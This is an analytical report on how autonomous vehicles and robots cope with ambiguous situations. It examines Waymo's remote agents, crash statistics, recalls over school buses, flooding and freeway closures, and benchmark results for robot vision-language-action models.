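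Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this was a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software. That is fair, since the cars handled most of the signals, but the company had designed the cars to depend on those operations.

Waymo's remedy is to have its cars request help less often. It can now notify the whole fleet of a regional power outage, so that cars at dark signals don't need to contact an agent. This is sensible, because one dark signal might be a broken bulb or a badly exposed image, while a known outage makes it very likely that the signal really is off. But the remedy only covers power cuts. An earthquake or a flood could leave hundreds of cars needing help with a different problem at once, when the city most needs clear roads.

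### What companies disclosed about remote operators

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts wrote to seven companies about their remote operators. His inquiry was not a committee investigation, and it relied on what the companies chose to tell him. According to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), all seven refused to disclose how often operators help their cars. Brooks judges driverless cars mainly by that figure.

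Waymo was the only company with operators overseas. About half its agents work in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. Tesla reported that its operators can also take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour.

The report emphasises communication delays. Average one-way delays ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, and Waymo's were 150 milliseconds to its American agents and 250 to those overseas. In 250 milliseconds, a car moving at 13 metres per second travels just over 3 metres. That could be dangerous if someone were steering remotely, but it matters little when the car is stopped and the operator needs several seconds to study the scene. Distance and delay are unlikely to explain the mistake in Austin, since the car was stopped and the agent was in Michigan.

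Every company claimed that its software would ignore dangerous guidance, and Waymo wrote that its system can reject an agent's suggestions. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites the Austin event as a reason to doubt this. Software can reject advice that would cause an obvious collision because it can check for one. But a car usually requests help with situations its software can't resolve, so the software is poorly equipped to detect a wrong answer.

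### What asking for help requires

For help to work, the robot has to recognise that it is unsure, have somewhere safe to wait, ask a good question and get a correct answer. If each of these conditions were met 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all four would be met only about 81 per cent of the time (0.95⁴).

Detecting uncertainty is the hardest part to guarantee, because the strangest scenes least resemble those used for calibration. A system that drives into a printed wall, as TransFuser++ did, may never detect that it is uncertain, and so never ask for help.

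A robot arm can hover above a wine glass while it waits for someone to answer, but a car in a motorway lane can't safely stop and wait. Several companies told Markey that their cars are designed to reach a safe state, typically by pulling over, if they can't get an answer in time. This works only if the car can find a way off the road without the help it was waiting for, and in San Francisco many cars stopped in traffic instead.

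A good question names the doubtful fact, shows the person the evidence, and makes the safe answer the easy one. In Austin, the agent needed only one word to send the car past the bus. The software could have required the agent to mark the bus's lights and stop arms in the image before letting the car move, much as AnchorReasoning requires a model to point to an object before citing it as a reason.

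Companies could measure how often their remote human agents answer correctly by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into the live requests. Without those error rates or the number of requests, nobody outside the companies can work out how much safety the agents add.

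## What the record of driverless cars shows

Waymo publishes far more about its crashes than about its remote agents. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven more than 270 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Sataua reports that, by Waymo's count, they had 82 per cent fewer crashes causing injury over that distance than comparable human drivers would have had, and 95 per cent fewer causing serious injury or worse. But between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo filed at least five recalls, over school buses, flood water, closed freeway lanes (twice) and police hand signals, and California banned its driverless cars from freeways.

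### How Waymo compares its cars with people

Waymo estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance, then compares that number with its own. According to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, the analysis covers 271 million miles in Atlanta, Austin, Phoenix, Los Angeles and San Francisco, and finds 841 fewer injury crashes. Together with the 82 per cent, that is enough to work out both counts:

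expected with human drivers = 841 / 0.82 ≈ 1,026

Waymo's own ≈ 1,026 − 841 = 185

Waymo's cars had about one injury crash every 1.5 million miles, compared with one every 264,000 miles for human drivers. Their rate was 93 per cent lower for crashes with pedestrians, 86 per cent lower for cyclists and 82 per cent lower for motorcyclists.

Chance can't explain a gap that large, because a count of 185 typically varies by only about 14 either way. The estimate of 1,026 is a likelier source of error, because it depends on records of human crashes, and people don't report all of theirs. Carscoops says roughly 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported, and concludes that the robotaxis are probably even safer than the figures suggest. That follows only if Waymo's estimate leaves those crashes out, in which case adding them would raise the reduction from 82 to 88 per cent. If the estimate already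 corrects for them and the correction is baseless, the reduction would fall to 73 per cent. The gap would disappear only if the true human rate were less than a fifth of Waymo's estimate.

The lower injury rate is probably real, at least on the roads the analysis covers, but it is less clear what it means. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars with poor brakes, so a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. Waymo operates in 15 metropolitan areas, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, and the comparison omits ten of them. Waymo first offered freeway trips to California passengers in November 2025, so the figures include little of the freeway driving that later got it banned. The figures also pool many versions of the software, which Reimer objects to.

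A record of 271 million miles is too short to compare death rates usefully. At the human rate that RAND used, that distance would involve about three deaths.

### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla's record looks much worse. A February 2026 Fortune article, which Sataua links to, rated Tesla's robotaxis four to eight times worse than human drivers.

A range that wide suggests that the result depends heavily on the choice of human baseline. Companies with driverless fleets have to report even the most minor crashes, while people leave about 60 per cent of property-damage crashes unreported, according to the estimate in Carscoops. If a comparison counts every robotaxi crash but only the human crashes reported to police, it understates the human rate by a factor of 1 / 0.4 = 2.5. After correcting for that, robotaxis would still crash more often than people, but 1.6 to 3.2 times as often rather than "four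 to eight times".

Tesla's cars also mostly had a person ready to take over, so their crash rate depends on the person as well as the software. Waymo's 82 per cent figure covers only injuries, so the two companies' figures can't settle the argument over lidar, and neither can their mileage.

### Five recalls

Recall reports give some evidence of how well a car reads a scene or predicts what others will do, which crash rates don't show. A company that finds a safety defect must describe the defect and its repair to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. For a driverless fleet, the repair is usually a software update, and the cars may have it before the company files the recall.

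| Filed | Vehicles | What the cars did | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Stopped or slowed for a school bus, then drove on too early | Software update |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for a flooded lane but might not stop | Limits on where and when cars drive |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Drove into freeway roadworks | Software update and changes to operations |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Drove in closed freeway lanes | None yet; the cars stay off freeways |
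| November 2026 | 4,488 | Stopped for an officer's hand signal, then might not stay stopped | Software update |

### School buses: a change in prediction

Waymo's account of the school-bus fault, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), is the clearest description of a prediction error in any of these documents. The cars had long had a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. That feature alone had not caused this kind of problem. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way.

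An invented example shows how that can happen without anyone changing the rule. Suppose a car moves aside whenever it forecasts a more than 50 per cent chance that it is blocking a bus. The old forecaster gives 40 per cent for a bus at the kerb and the new one gives 60, so the car now moves aside. The new forecaster may well be better on average, since most bus drivers stopped at a kerb do want to pull out. But the driver of a school bus with its stop arm extended isn't waiting for anyone to clear the road, and the forecast needed to take the arm into account.

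The first event Waymo traces to this fault happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then kept going. Police or school authorities issued 12 citations for the same behaviour between 25 September and 14 November. Engineers found the cause in October, and the fleet received the fix between 5 and 17 November.

This partly answers Koopman's question about whether the cars started passing school buses that autumn or had been doing it all along. Waymo dates this particular fault to the August release, but its engineers found it while studying "increased rates" of such events, which implies that cars had occasionally passed them before.

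Illegal passes continued after the fix. In a letter in the file of NHTSA's first inquiry, the Austin school district counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of those five cars may not yet have had the update, which took until 17 November to reach the whole fleet. In one case a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

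Texas authorities asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts. Waymo refused because it believed its recent fixes were enough, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Two more incidents followed in Austin within three days in January. One was the pass caused by a remote agent's wrong answer. The other, on 14 January, involved a bus on a special-needs route, and NTSB investigators are also looking at it.

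On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006) into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the repair.

Most of the incidents came after the repair, but this is weaker evidence against the repair than it sounds, because the period after it was longer. If there were 20 incidents in the two months before the repair and 25 in the next six months of school, most would have come after it even though the monthly rate fell from 10 to about 4. Waymo replied that it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). This is also weaker evidence than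 it sounds, because few school buses run in the summer holidays and a citation requires someone to have recorded the car passing the bus.

Even so, if the August release had caused all the incidents, they should have nearly stopped by December. Either the fix worked only partly, or the cars also pass school buses for reasons the recall report doesn't cover. The agent's wrong answer is one such reason, and there may be others.

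### Flood water: detected but not avoided

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo writes that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and drove on at a lower speed.

Water is a good example of ambiguous perception, because a shallow puddle and a dangerous flood can have the same flat, reflective surface. Tesla's Elluswamy was proud of a car that steered around a puddle, but that car had an empty lane to use. Without one, a car must either stop or drive through. Slowing down helps with a doubtful shape at the kerb, because it gives the car time to look again and softens any impact, but it doesn't make deep water safe to drive through.

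If entering deep water is 100 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the car should stop whenever the chance of deep water is above 1 per cent. On a fast road, stopping is also dangerous because a driver behind may not react in time. If that makes a needless stop five times as bad, the threshold rises to 5 per cent. This trade-off might explain why the defect affected only higher-speed roads, although Waymo gives no explanation.

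As an interim repair, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from such roads when flooding was likely. This is prudent, but it does not make the cars better at judging a flooded road. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall in May, Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy.

### Closed freeway lanes

Freeway closures gave Waymo more trouble than anything else in 2026:

| Dates in 2026 | Cars that entered closed lanes or roadworks | Circumstances |
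|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 | Phoenix; drove past signs closing the ramp |
| 18 May | 7 | San Francisco Bay Area; drove between cones |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | After the June recall repair |
| 9 November | 3 | After a further software update on 6 November |

None of these 24 entries caused a collision or an injury.

The first 13 led to the June recall. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the system put too much weight on avoiding other dangers on the freeway "and/or" didn't recognise the roadworks. Only the second explanation describes a misreading of the scene. Under the first, a car could recognise a row of cones as a closure and still make the bad choice to drive in, because it ranked a fast-approaching lorry as the greater danger. Waymo's wording leaves open how many of the Bay Area entries were of each kind. For Phoenix, Waymo says more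 definitely that the cars did not recognise the closure signs.

A passenger's account suggests how a car can come to enter a closed lane. Elliot Slade told ABC7 (*California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone*) that his car first tried to merge into other lanes on Highway 101, then drove through the cones and sped up, with a highway patrol car behind it and someone shouting "Stop Waymo". A planner that mainly avoids collisions would rate an empty lane as safe, so a car that can't find a gap in the open lanes may take the closed one.

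The June repair addressed both faults. Waymo improved the recognition of roadworks, gave them higher priority relative to other hazards, and made cars slow down when they detect that they may be in a work zone. Slowing down before the car is certain is the right response to ambiguity, for the same reason that an 11 per cent chance of a child justified braking. Waymo also made changes to identify planned closures in advance and gave remote agents more ability to help a car that had driven into one.

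Sources differ about when freeway driving resumed. Waymo told NHTSA that it began resuming "freeway operations" on 25 June, four days before the last cars received the new software. Sataua writes that freeway rides came back gradually from late July. Both can be right if the cars first returned to freeways without paying passengers, but neither source confirms this.

Koopman, in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, counts the June recall as the third time a hasty repair had failed. Eight cars entered closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to recall documents described in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 6 November Waymo updated the software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", but three days later three more cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty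 Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

We can't tell from those eleven entries whether the June repair helped, because nobody has published how many closures the cars handled correctly, or how many freeway miles they drove before and after the repair. But Waymo had known about this kind of mistake, studied it and tried to remove it. Roadworks with cones are common and familiar, so the long tail of unseen situations doesn't explain the mistake.

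### The traffic break and the California ban

Two incidents in early November led the state to get involved. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Highway 280 in San Francisco, another Waymo car tried to get past California Highway Patrol cars that were running a traffic break.

Hogan explains the manoeuvre in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. One or more patrol cars join the freeway with their lights on and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. This opens a gap in the traffic ahead of them, where crews can clear debris or deal with a crash. Hogan had never heard of the practice when he first encountered it, but he guessed that an officer swerving with flashing lights wanted other drivers to keep back, so he stayed behind. The Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to get by, until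 the police blocked that too.

The argument for general knowledge is strongest here. Correctly predicting that the patrol car will move to block anyone who tries to pass depends on knowing what police cars are for, which a vision-language model is supposed to supply. A forecaster that works from positions and speeds has only the tracks of a slow vehicle drifting from side to side with open road beyond it, and passing such a vehicle is normally reasonable. Waymo's design includes a vision-language model, but the company hasn't said what the model inferred about the patrol cars or whether the driverless car used it.

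The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November and announced it on the 17th. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and the cars' repeated entries into roadworks despite earlier corrective action. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets, but continued to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. To get the restriction lifted, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can safely detect and respond to roadworks, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

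Waymo filed both November recalls on the 19th and announced them the next day. Its only remedy so far for the problem with closed lanes is to keep its cars off freeways.

### An officer who disappears from view

The other November recall came after a collision. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions at a junction, and then something temporarily hid the officer. NHTSA said the car might stop for an officer's signal but not stay stopped, according to *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet Jiemian (界面). The affected software predates an update of 17 September, and Waymo finished installing the repair on 6 November.

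Interpreting the gesture was apparently not the difficulty, since the car obeyed it. What probably failed was memory, or the judgement of how long an order lasts. Suppose an officer holds traffic for an average of 30 seconds, and the order is equally likely to end at any moment. The chance that it still applies after t seconds out of sight is

P(still in force) = e^(−t/30)

If a passing lorry hides the officer for 3 seconds, the chance that the officer is still there is e^(−0.1), or about 90 per cent. A car that assumes the officer has left will therefore be wrong about nine times out of ten. The Uber car in Tempe had a related flaw. Whenever it reclassified an object, it ignored the object's earlier positions. Waymo has not published enough to show whether its system discarded the officer's order or kept it but gave it too little weight.

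A model can score perfectly on a hand-signal test that uses photographs of officers and still fail at a junction, where a lorry may block its view of the officer a moment later.

### The child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near a primary school in Santa Monica. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reconstructs the events from the car's cameras and one at the school. The car had just dropped off a passenger outside the school and turned the corner, empty, at 17 mph. Five vehicles were queued on the other side of the road. The girl got out of the last one, moved to its front and crossed quickly through the gap between it and a large Chevrolet Suburban. The car braked but hit her with its front right corner. She had minor injuries and walked to the kerb.

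NHTSA wrote in its opening document, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), that the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. The later account instead describes a queue of cars at a stop sign. The difference affects how surprising it was that she ran out, because parents often let children out of cars in a school queue.

The speed limit at that spot was 25 mph, and a zone with a limit of 15 had ended about 40 feet earlier. At 17 mph a car covers 7.6 metres each second. If it takes 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it needs

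7.6 × 0.2 + 7.6² / (2 × 8) ≈ 5.1 metres

to stop. At 10 mph it would need 2.1 metres. The NTSB hasn't yet released the distance at which the girl came into view. If it was 4 metres, then no detector, however good, could have prevented the collision at 17 mph, and only an earlier decision to slow down could have.

NHTSA is therefore asking whether the car was cautious enough given the time of day, the school and the other children nearby. This involves predicting what people will do before the car can see them. The car had evidence for approaching more slowly, since it had just stopped outside the school. But it was already going 8 mph below the speed limit, and many human drivers would have been going faster. The NTSB has not determined a probable cause, and the collision may not have involved any misreading.

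### Why low crash rates and repeated mistakes are compatible

A misreading causes a crash only if somebody is in the way. When a car passes a stopped school bus, the children have usually crossed already or not yet started, and a closed lane is empty for most of its length. Waymo also points out in its school-bus report that its cars could detect and avoid people while passing the buses. Avoiding obstacles takes much less understanding than interpreting a scene, so a car can misjudge what a scene means and still avoid hitting anyone.

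The mistakes are also rare compared with the amount of driving. Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week. The eleven closed-lane entries of the autumn fell within 40 days, in which it would have given nearly three million rides, so there was about one entry for every 260,000. (Most rides don't use a freeway, so the rate per freeway ride must have been a good deal higher.)

Crash totals would not reveal the danger even if it were real. If each entry into a closed lane had a 1 per cent chance of injuring someone, the 24 entries would add, on average, about a quarter of one injury crash to a total of roughly 185. Such a fault could take years to show up in the crash statistics, and the first sign of it might be the death of a road worker. None of the 24 entries led to a crash, but by the rule of three, that is compatible with a risk of up to about 12 per cent per entry, assuming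 the entries were independent.

Five driverless cars entered the same kind of closure on 19 April, seven on 18 May, and three on 5 November. Cars running the same software are likely to repeat an error until someone intervenes, whereas when a human driver misreads a row of cones, the next driver may read it correctly. A fleet can therefore make fewer errors than people overall and still produce clusters of errors that human drivers rarely produce.

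Most of these mistakes have no human benchmark. Waymo's safety board looked at how often people illegally pass school buses before it decided on the December recall, but the recall report doesn't include the figures. People do pass them illegally, as four drivers did in Austin on 12 January. Without rates for both, nobody can tell whether Waymo's cars pass school buses illegally more often than people do or are just more closely watched.

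A larger fleet would also produce more of these mistakes. Hogan's outlet, InsideEVs, reports that Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, about four and a half times the number it recalled in November. If each car drove as much and erred as often as now, the 24 entries would become more than 100. This lends some support to Reimer's view, in Sataua, that robotaxis have to be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand.

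### Which part of the system failed?

NHTSA's recall form has a field for the cause of the defect, but Waymo left it blank in its reports on school buses, flood water and the first freeway recall. The cause would be the most useful fact for judging whether large models help.

According to the descriptions, in three of the five recalls the car had registered the bus, the water or the officer before it did the wrong thing, so a sharper camera or another lidar would probably not have helped. The faults lay in what the system predicted, remembered or ranked as important. This fits the simulated tests in which PlanT 2.0 received the exact position of every obstacle and still failed on two in five unfamiliar scenes.

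The record doesn't show which component was responsible. When a car drives between two cones, the encoder may have missed them, or the vision-language model may have failed to recognise a closure, or the decoder may have ranked a nearby lorry above the closure. Waymo's independent check may then have approved the path, since driving down an empty lane breaks no physical limit and hits nothing. Each of these failures would need a different repair and would be evidence against a different part of Waymo's design. The statement in the school-bus report that the system "reasoned that it should proceed" doesn't mean that a language model did the reasoning, because engineers also use "reasoned" to describe what a few lines of ordinary code do.

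These failures also don't prove Tesla's or Wayve's case that one network would do better. The school-bus fault does look like the kind they warn about, in which a new forecaster feeds an old rule that nobody had adapted to it. But retraining an end-to-end network could cause the same kind of unexpected fault, and engineers would have no separate forecast to inspect afterwards. Waymo's engineers took about a month to trace the fault to a change in prediction. They have yet to explain publicly why cars kept passing buses after the repair, which is now the subject of NHTSA's query.

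## Robots in homes, warehouses and on pavements

No regulator publishes recall reports like Waymo's for robots that fold laundry or carry boxes, so most of the evidence about them comes from laboratories. These robots face the same two problems as cars, but they have some advantages. A robot arm can usually stop without endangering anyone, and it can touch or lift an ambiguous object to learn more about it. But an arm has to touch things to do its job, and an error of two centimetres, which would rarely matter to a car, is enough to knock over a glass.

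### Glasses, closed cartons and bitten apples

Many robots use a depth camera, which sends out infrared light and calculates distance from what comes back. Most of that light passes through a drinking glass, so the camera may measure the distance to the wall behind it. If the glass is 60 centimetres away and the wall 75, a gripper guided by that measurement will reach 15 centimetres too far. A polished pan causes a similar error by reflecting the light elsewhere. A vision-language model can often recognise the glass in an ordinary photograph from its rim and highlights, but recognising the glass doesn't give its exact position, which the robot needs to grasp it.

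A robot can judge a container's hidden contents more easily by lifting it than by looking at it. A closed milk carton looks the same full or empty, but a litre of milk weighs about a kilogram, so a force sensor in the robot's wrist can detect the difference as soon as the carton leaves the table.

The state of an object can matter more than its name. *Active Clarification in Human-Robot Interaction via Object State Perception and Reasoning* (Sun, 2026) gives the example of a robot clearing a table with a bitten apple on it. The mother would throw the apple away, and the grandfather would put it in the fridge. A robot that labels it only "apple" may put it in the cupboard with the whole ones. Even a robot that notices the bite can't tell from the image whose rule to follow, so it has to remember or ask, as KnowNo did about the two bowls.

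A robot can resolve other unclear requests by looking around. Valentine and Wollowski (2025), in *Assessment of the Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models*, wrote 229 vague commands about 20 simulated rooms, such as "Point at the small blue appliance on the counter", which meant the toaster. GPT-4o, now an old model, resolved 82 per cent of the ambiguities. Claude 3.5 Sonnet resolved 69 per cent, partly because it also flagged plain words such as "pick up" as unclear, an error that would lead a robot to ask many unnecessary questions.

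### How π0.7 moves an arm

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues) describes a vision-language-action model that the company Physical Intelligence released in April 2026. The model has about five billion parameters and controls several kinds of robot arm.

Suppose someone asks a robot to move the food from the microwave to the table. A high-level model first breaks the job into steps, such as "pick up the plate of food in the microwave". An image generator then draws what the robot's cameras should show once the step is done. The picture helps because the words don't specify how to grip the plate. Generating it takes 1.25 seconds on four data-centre processors, and the arm keeps moving in the meantime.

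The main model's backbone, which started as Google's Gemma 3, takes in the instruction, the picture, the positions of the robot's joints and up to four camera views, each with up to six frames taken a second apart. A smaller network then generates the movement by flow matching, the method Alpamayo uses for driving. It outputs 50 commands at a time, or one second of movement on most of the robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 before switching to a new plan, so if somebody moves the plate, the arm can start to adjust in roughly half a second. Each plan takes 38 to 127 milliseconds to compute.

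Physical Intelligence also trained the model on clumsy and failed attempts, each labelled with its duration, a quality score from 1 to 5 and whether the robot made a mistake. In use, the software prompts the model for quality 5 and no mistakes. In a laundry-folding test, adding lower-quality recordings improved the model trained with these labels but could worsen a version trained without them.

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data, using 14 scenarios of three to six instructions each. It followed clearly more instructions than the company's earlier models did. Across all their experiments, its success rate was often above 90 per cent on tasks it had trained on, and between 60 and 80 per cent on new tasks or on familiar tasks with a new robot. If it succeeded at each unfamiliar task 70 per cent of the time, it would complete all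 five tasks in a set of five about one time in six.

In one test, π0.7 folded shirts with a pair of large industrial arms, although its training data had no examples of those arms folding laundry. It succeeded 80 per cent of the time. Ten experienced operators, who had also never folded a shirt with those arms, made three attempts each by remote control and succeeded 81 per cent of the time. With only 30 attempts, chance can shift a rate of 80 per cent by about 14 points either way, so the result shows that the robot was in the same range as the people, but not that it was equally good.

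It is also hard to establish what counts as unfamiliar. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset is so large that it may contain related skills under another label. They found that removing the most varied fifth of the robot data hurt performance on new tasks much more than removing a random fifth, so variety matters as well as quantity. Simply asking the robot to do a long new job, such as cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, didn't work. A person had to talk it through the job step by step, after which the researchers could train the high-level model on those instructions.

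Google DeepMind (2026) also found that a model's success on a new kind of robot depends on how much data it has from that robot. The company tested Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 on two kinds of robot that were not in the model's main training data. As the hours of data per task increased, the success rate rose from 7 to 53 per cent on one robot and from 24 to 76 per cent on the other.

### Moving the soup and the camera

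The usual test for manipulation models is LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket. Many models now succeed more than 90 per cent of the time, but the test scenes closely resemble the training scenes. Several research groups have therefore tested trained models on altered scenes.

*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) moved the objects or slightly altered the tasks, and models that had scored above 90 per cent did far worse. On one group of tasks with the objects moved, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded, and π0.5, a predecessor of π0.7, succeeded 38 per cent of the time.

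LIBERO-Plus, a larger set of 10,030 altered tasks, also changes the viewpoint. It moves the camera closer or further away, shifts it around the scene, or turns it on the spot (*OFlow*, 2026). OpenVLA's success rate fell to 0.8 per cent under these changes, according to *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). This is probably because the model had learned to link a position in the image directly to a position of the arm. If the camera moves to the left, the can appears further right in the image, and the arm reaches for the wrong place.

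Newer models do much better. In the same results, a 2026 model succeeds 80 per cent of the time when the camera is moved and 73 per cent across all kinds of change, compared with 16 per cent for OpenVLA. *StarVLA-α* (2026) reports that its model transfers well to LIBERO-Plus after training only on the standard scenes, so narrow training data doesn't always lead to a collapse in performance. Larger changes still cause more failures. The model in *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) succeeded on 91 per cent of tasks at the easiest of five levels and 56 per cent at the hardest.

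The most thorough of these tests is *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), which tested 17 models on eight tasks under 42 kinds of change, some made before the robot started and others while it was working. The table gives success rates in per cent for five of the models. The three middle columns cover specific changes made before the start.

| Model | No change | Objects or obstacles changed | Camera or image changed | Instruction reworded | All changes before the start | All changes during the task |
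|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 65 | 25 | 34 | 68 | 34 | 36 |
| π0.5 | 93 | 61 | 43 | 93 | 67 | 74 |
| MolmoAct2 | 97 | 64 | 65 | 95 | 71 | 77 |
| FastWAM | 98 | 44 | 5 | 90 | 56 | 70 |
| LingBot-VA | 98 | 52 | 36 | 97 | 69 | 82 |

Rewording the instruction did almost no harm, but that may be because the models were ignoring it. When the researchers replaced some instructions with meaningless tokens, models moved the arm in nearly the same way. When they took the soup away, models still made the motion of grasping it. The researchers observed this in particular cases and don't treat it as proof that the models had memorised the tasks. The results resemble those of the driving model that did equally well without images.

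Wording mattered more in LIBERO-Plus, which adds irrelevant remarks to the instructions and replaces the names of objects with descriptions. OpenVLA succeeded on only 23 per cent of those tasks. π0.7 seems to follow instructions more closely than its predecessors. In Physical Intelligence's data, robots always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. When Ai and colleagues asked for the reverse, π0.7 did markedly better than the earlier models, which tended to follow the pattern in the data.

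Precise fitting is a separate weakness. In tests reported in *Embodied Interpretability* (2026), π0.5 always succeeded at taking meat off a grill but never at fitting a part onto a square peg or a shape into a sorter, although it had trained on all three tasks. Its average success rate on tasks it had not trained on was 24 per cent.

More general knowledge doesn't yet make up for this. *WorldLeague* (2026) tested 13 systems on 60 simulated tasks that require physical skill and reasoning. The best system, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, is one of the strongest general-purpose models available, and it fully completed 13 of the 60 tasks.

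Success rates can also leave out damage. A robot that puts the cup away but breaks a vase on the way would get a perfect score on a test that checks only where the cup ends up. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) found many mistakes in simulation that the usual scoring does not count.

### What a particular body can do

Before choosing an action, a robot has to judge what its own body can do with an object. General models learned mostly from pictures and descriptions of people, but many robots don't have hands. In *Assessing VLM-Driven Semantic-Affordance Inference for Non-Humanoid Robot Morphologies*, Jones, Hauert and Santos-Rodriguez (2026) described six small wheeled robots to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. Each robot had one ability: to scoop, push, lift, cut, pick or collect. The researchers then gave the models images containing 100 kinds of object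 and had them list what each robot could use its ability on.

They rarely credited a robot with an ability it lacked, but they often missed things it could do. Missing an ability is the safer error, but a robot wrongly judged unable to move a box out of its way will stay where it is, much like Trautman's frozen robot in a crowd.

The models' answers were not always cautious. The lifting robot could raise only things it could get underneath, yet GPT-5 and Claude listed objects lying on the ground. The cutting robot could cut only paper, plastic or wood, but the models also listed a golf ball, a screwdriver and a paint pot. So the models were least reliable when the answer depended on geometry or on what something was made of. They did better with food and sports equipment than with building materials, which people photograph less often in use.

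Some of the models' apparent caution comes from the scoring. When the researchers described a humanoid with all of a person's abilities, the models often suggested throwing a ball or squeezing a soft toy. The scoring counted only pushing, picking and lifting, so a sensible answer could register as a miss. People also judged which answers were correct, and no robot tried the actions. Telling the models their task, such as tidying a room, improved the scores slightly in a first trial. Each answer took three to ten seconds, which is fast enough for planning a job but too slow for catching something that slips.

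### People within reach

A robot that shares a workspace with people has to predict how they will move their hands and bodies as well as the paths they will take. In *Context-Aware Human Behavior Prediction Using Multimodal Large Language Models*, Liu, Lerch and colleagues (2025) gave general models a record of what a person in a room had been doing and asked what the person would be doing three seconds later, such as sitting on the sofa and touching the table. The best combination of model and prompt was 66 per cent accurate on 329 recorded sequences. But the person's actions didn't change in 53 per cent of the sequences, so a program that always predicted "no change" would have scored at least 53 per cent. Adding one image raised GPT-4o's score only from 57 to 58 per cent.

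At very short range, a robot can use touch instead of predicting some of what a person will do. When it hands someone a mug, it must not let go until the person has a firm hold. A force sensor in the wrist can detect the person taking the weight, which is better evidence than a prediction from a camera. A general model could help the robot recognise that someone wants the mug and which hand they have free. Driving involves the same division between interpreting the situation and timing the response.

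Safety standards mostly avoid relying on forecasts. The main one for industrial robots, ISO 10218, which its publisher revised in 2025, allows two common ways of working near people. In one, the robot slows or stops before anyone can reach it. Leaving aside allowances for sensor error, the distance it must keep is

distance = person's speed × (reaction time + braking time) + distance the robot moves before it stops

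The usual assumption is that a person approaches at 1.6 metres per second. Suppose a robot arm moves towards her at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes evenly to a halt in another 0.3. In that time she covers 0.64 metres and the arm covers 0.25, so the arm has to begin stopping when she is about 0.9 metres away. If the arm relied on a VLM to detect her, and its reaction time rose to 2 seconds as a result, the distance would be 5.8 metres, which is more than the width of most kitchens.

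The other way is to limit the arm's force so that contact doesn't injure anyone. The limits vary by body part, and are much lower for the face than for a hand. Force limits work well when engineers know what the robot will hold. A household robot may pick up a kitchen knife or a pan of boiling water, which can injure someone with very little force, so it also has to recognise what it is holding.

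The parts that stop an industrial robot must also be very reliable, typically failing dangerously less than once in a million hours. Showing this through use alone would take 3 million hours without such a failure, by the rule of three. Manufacturers therefore tend to use simple, certified sensors to stop the robot, much as Mobileye keeps generative models out of its braking.

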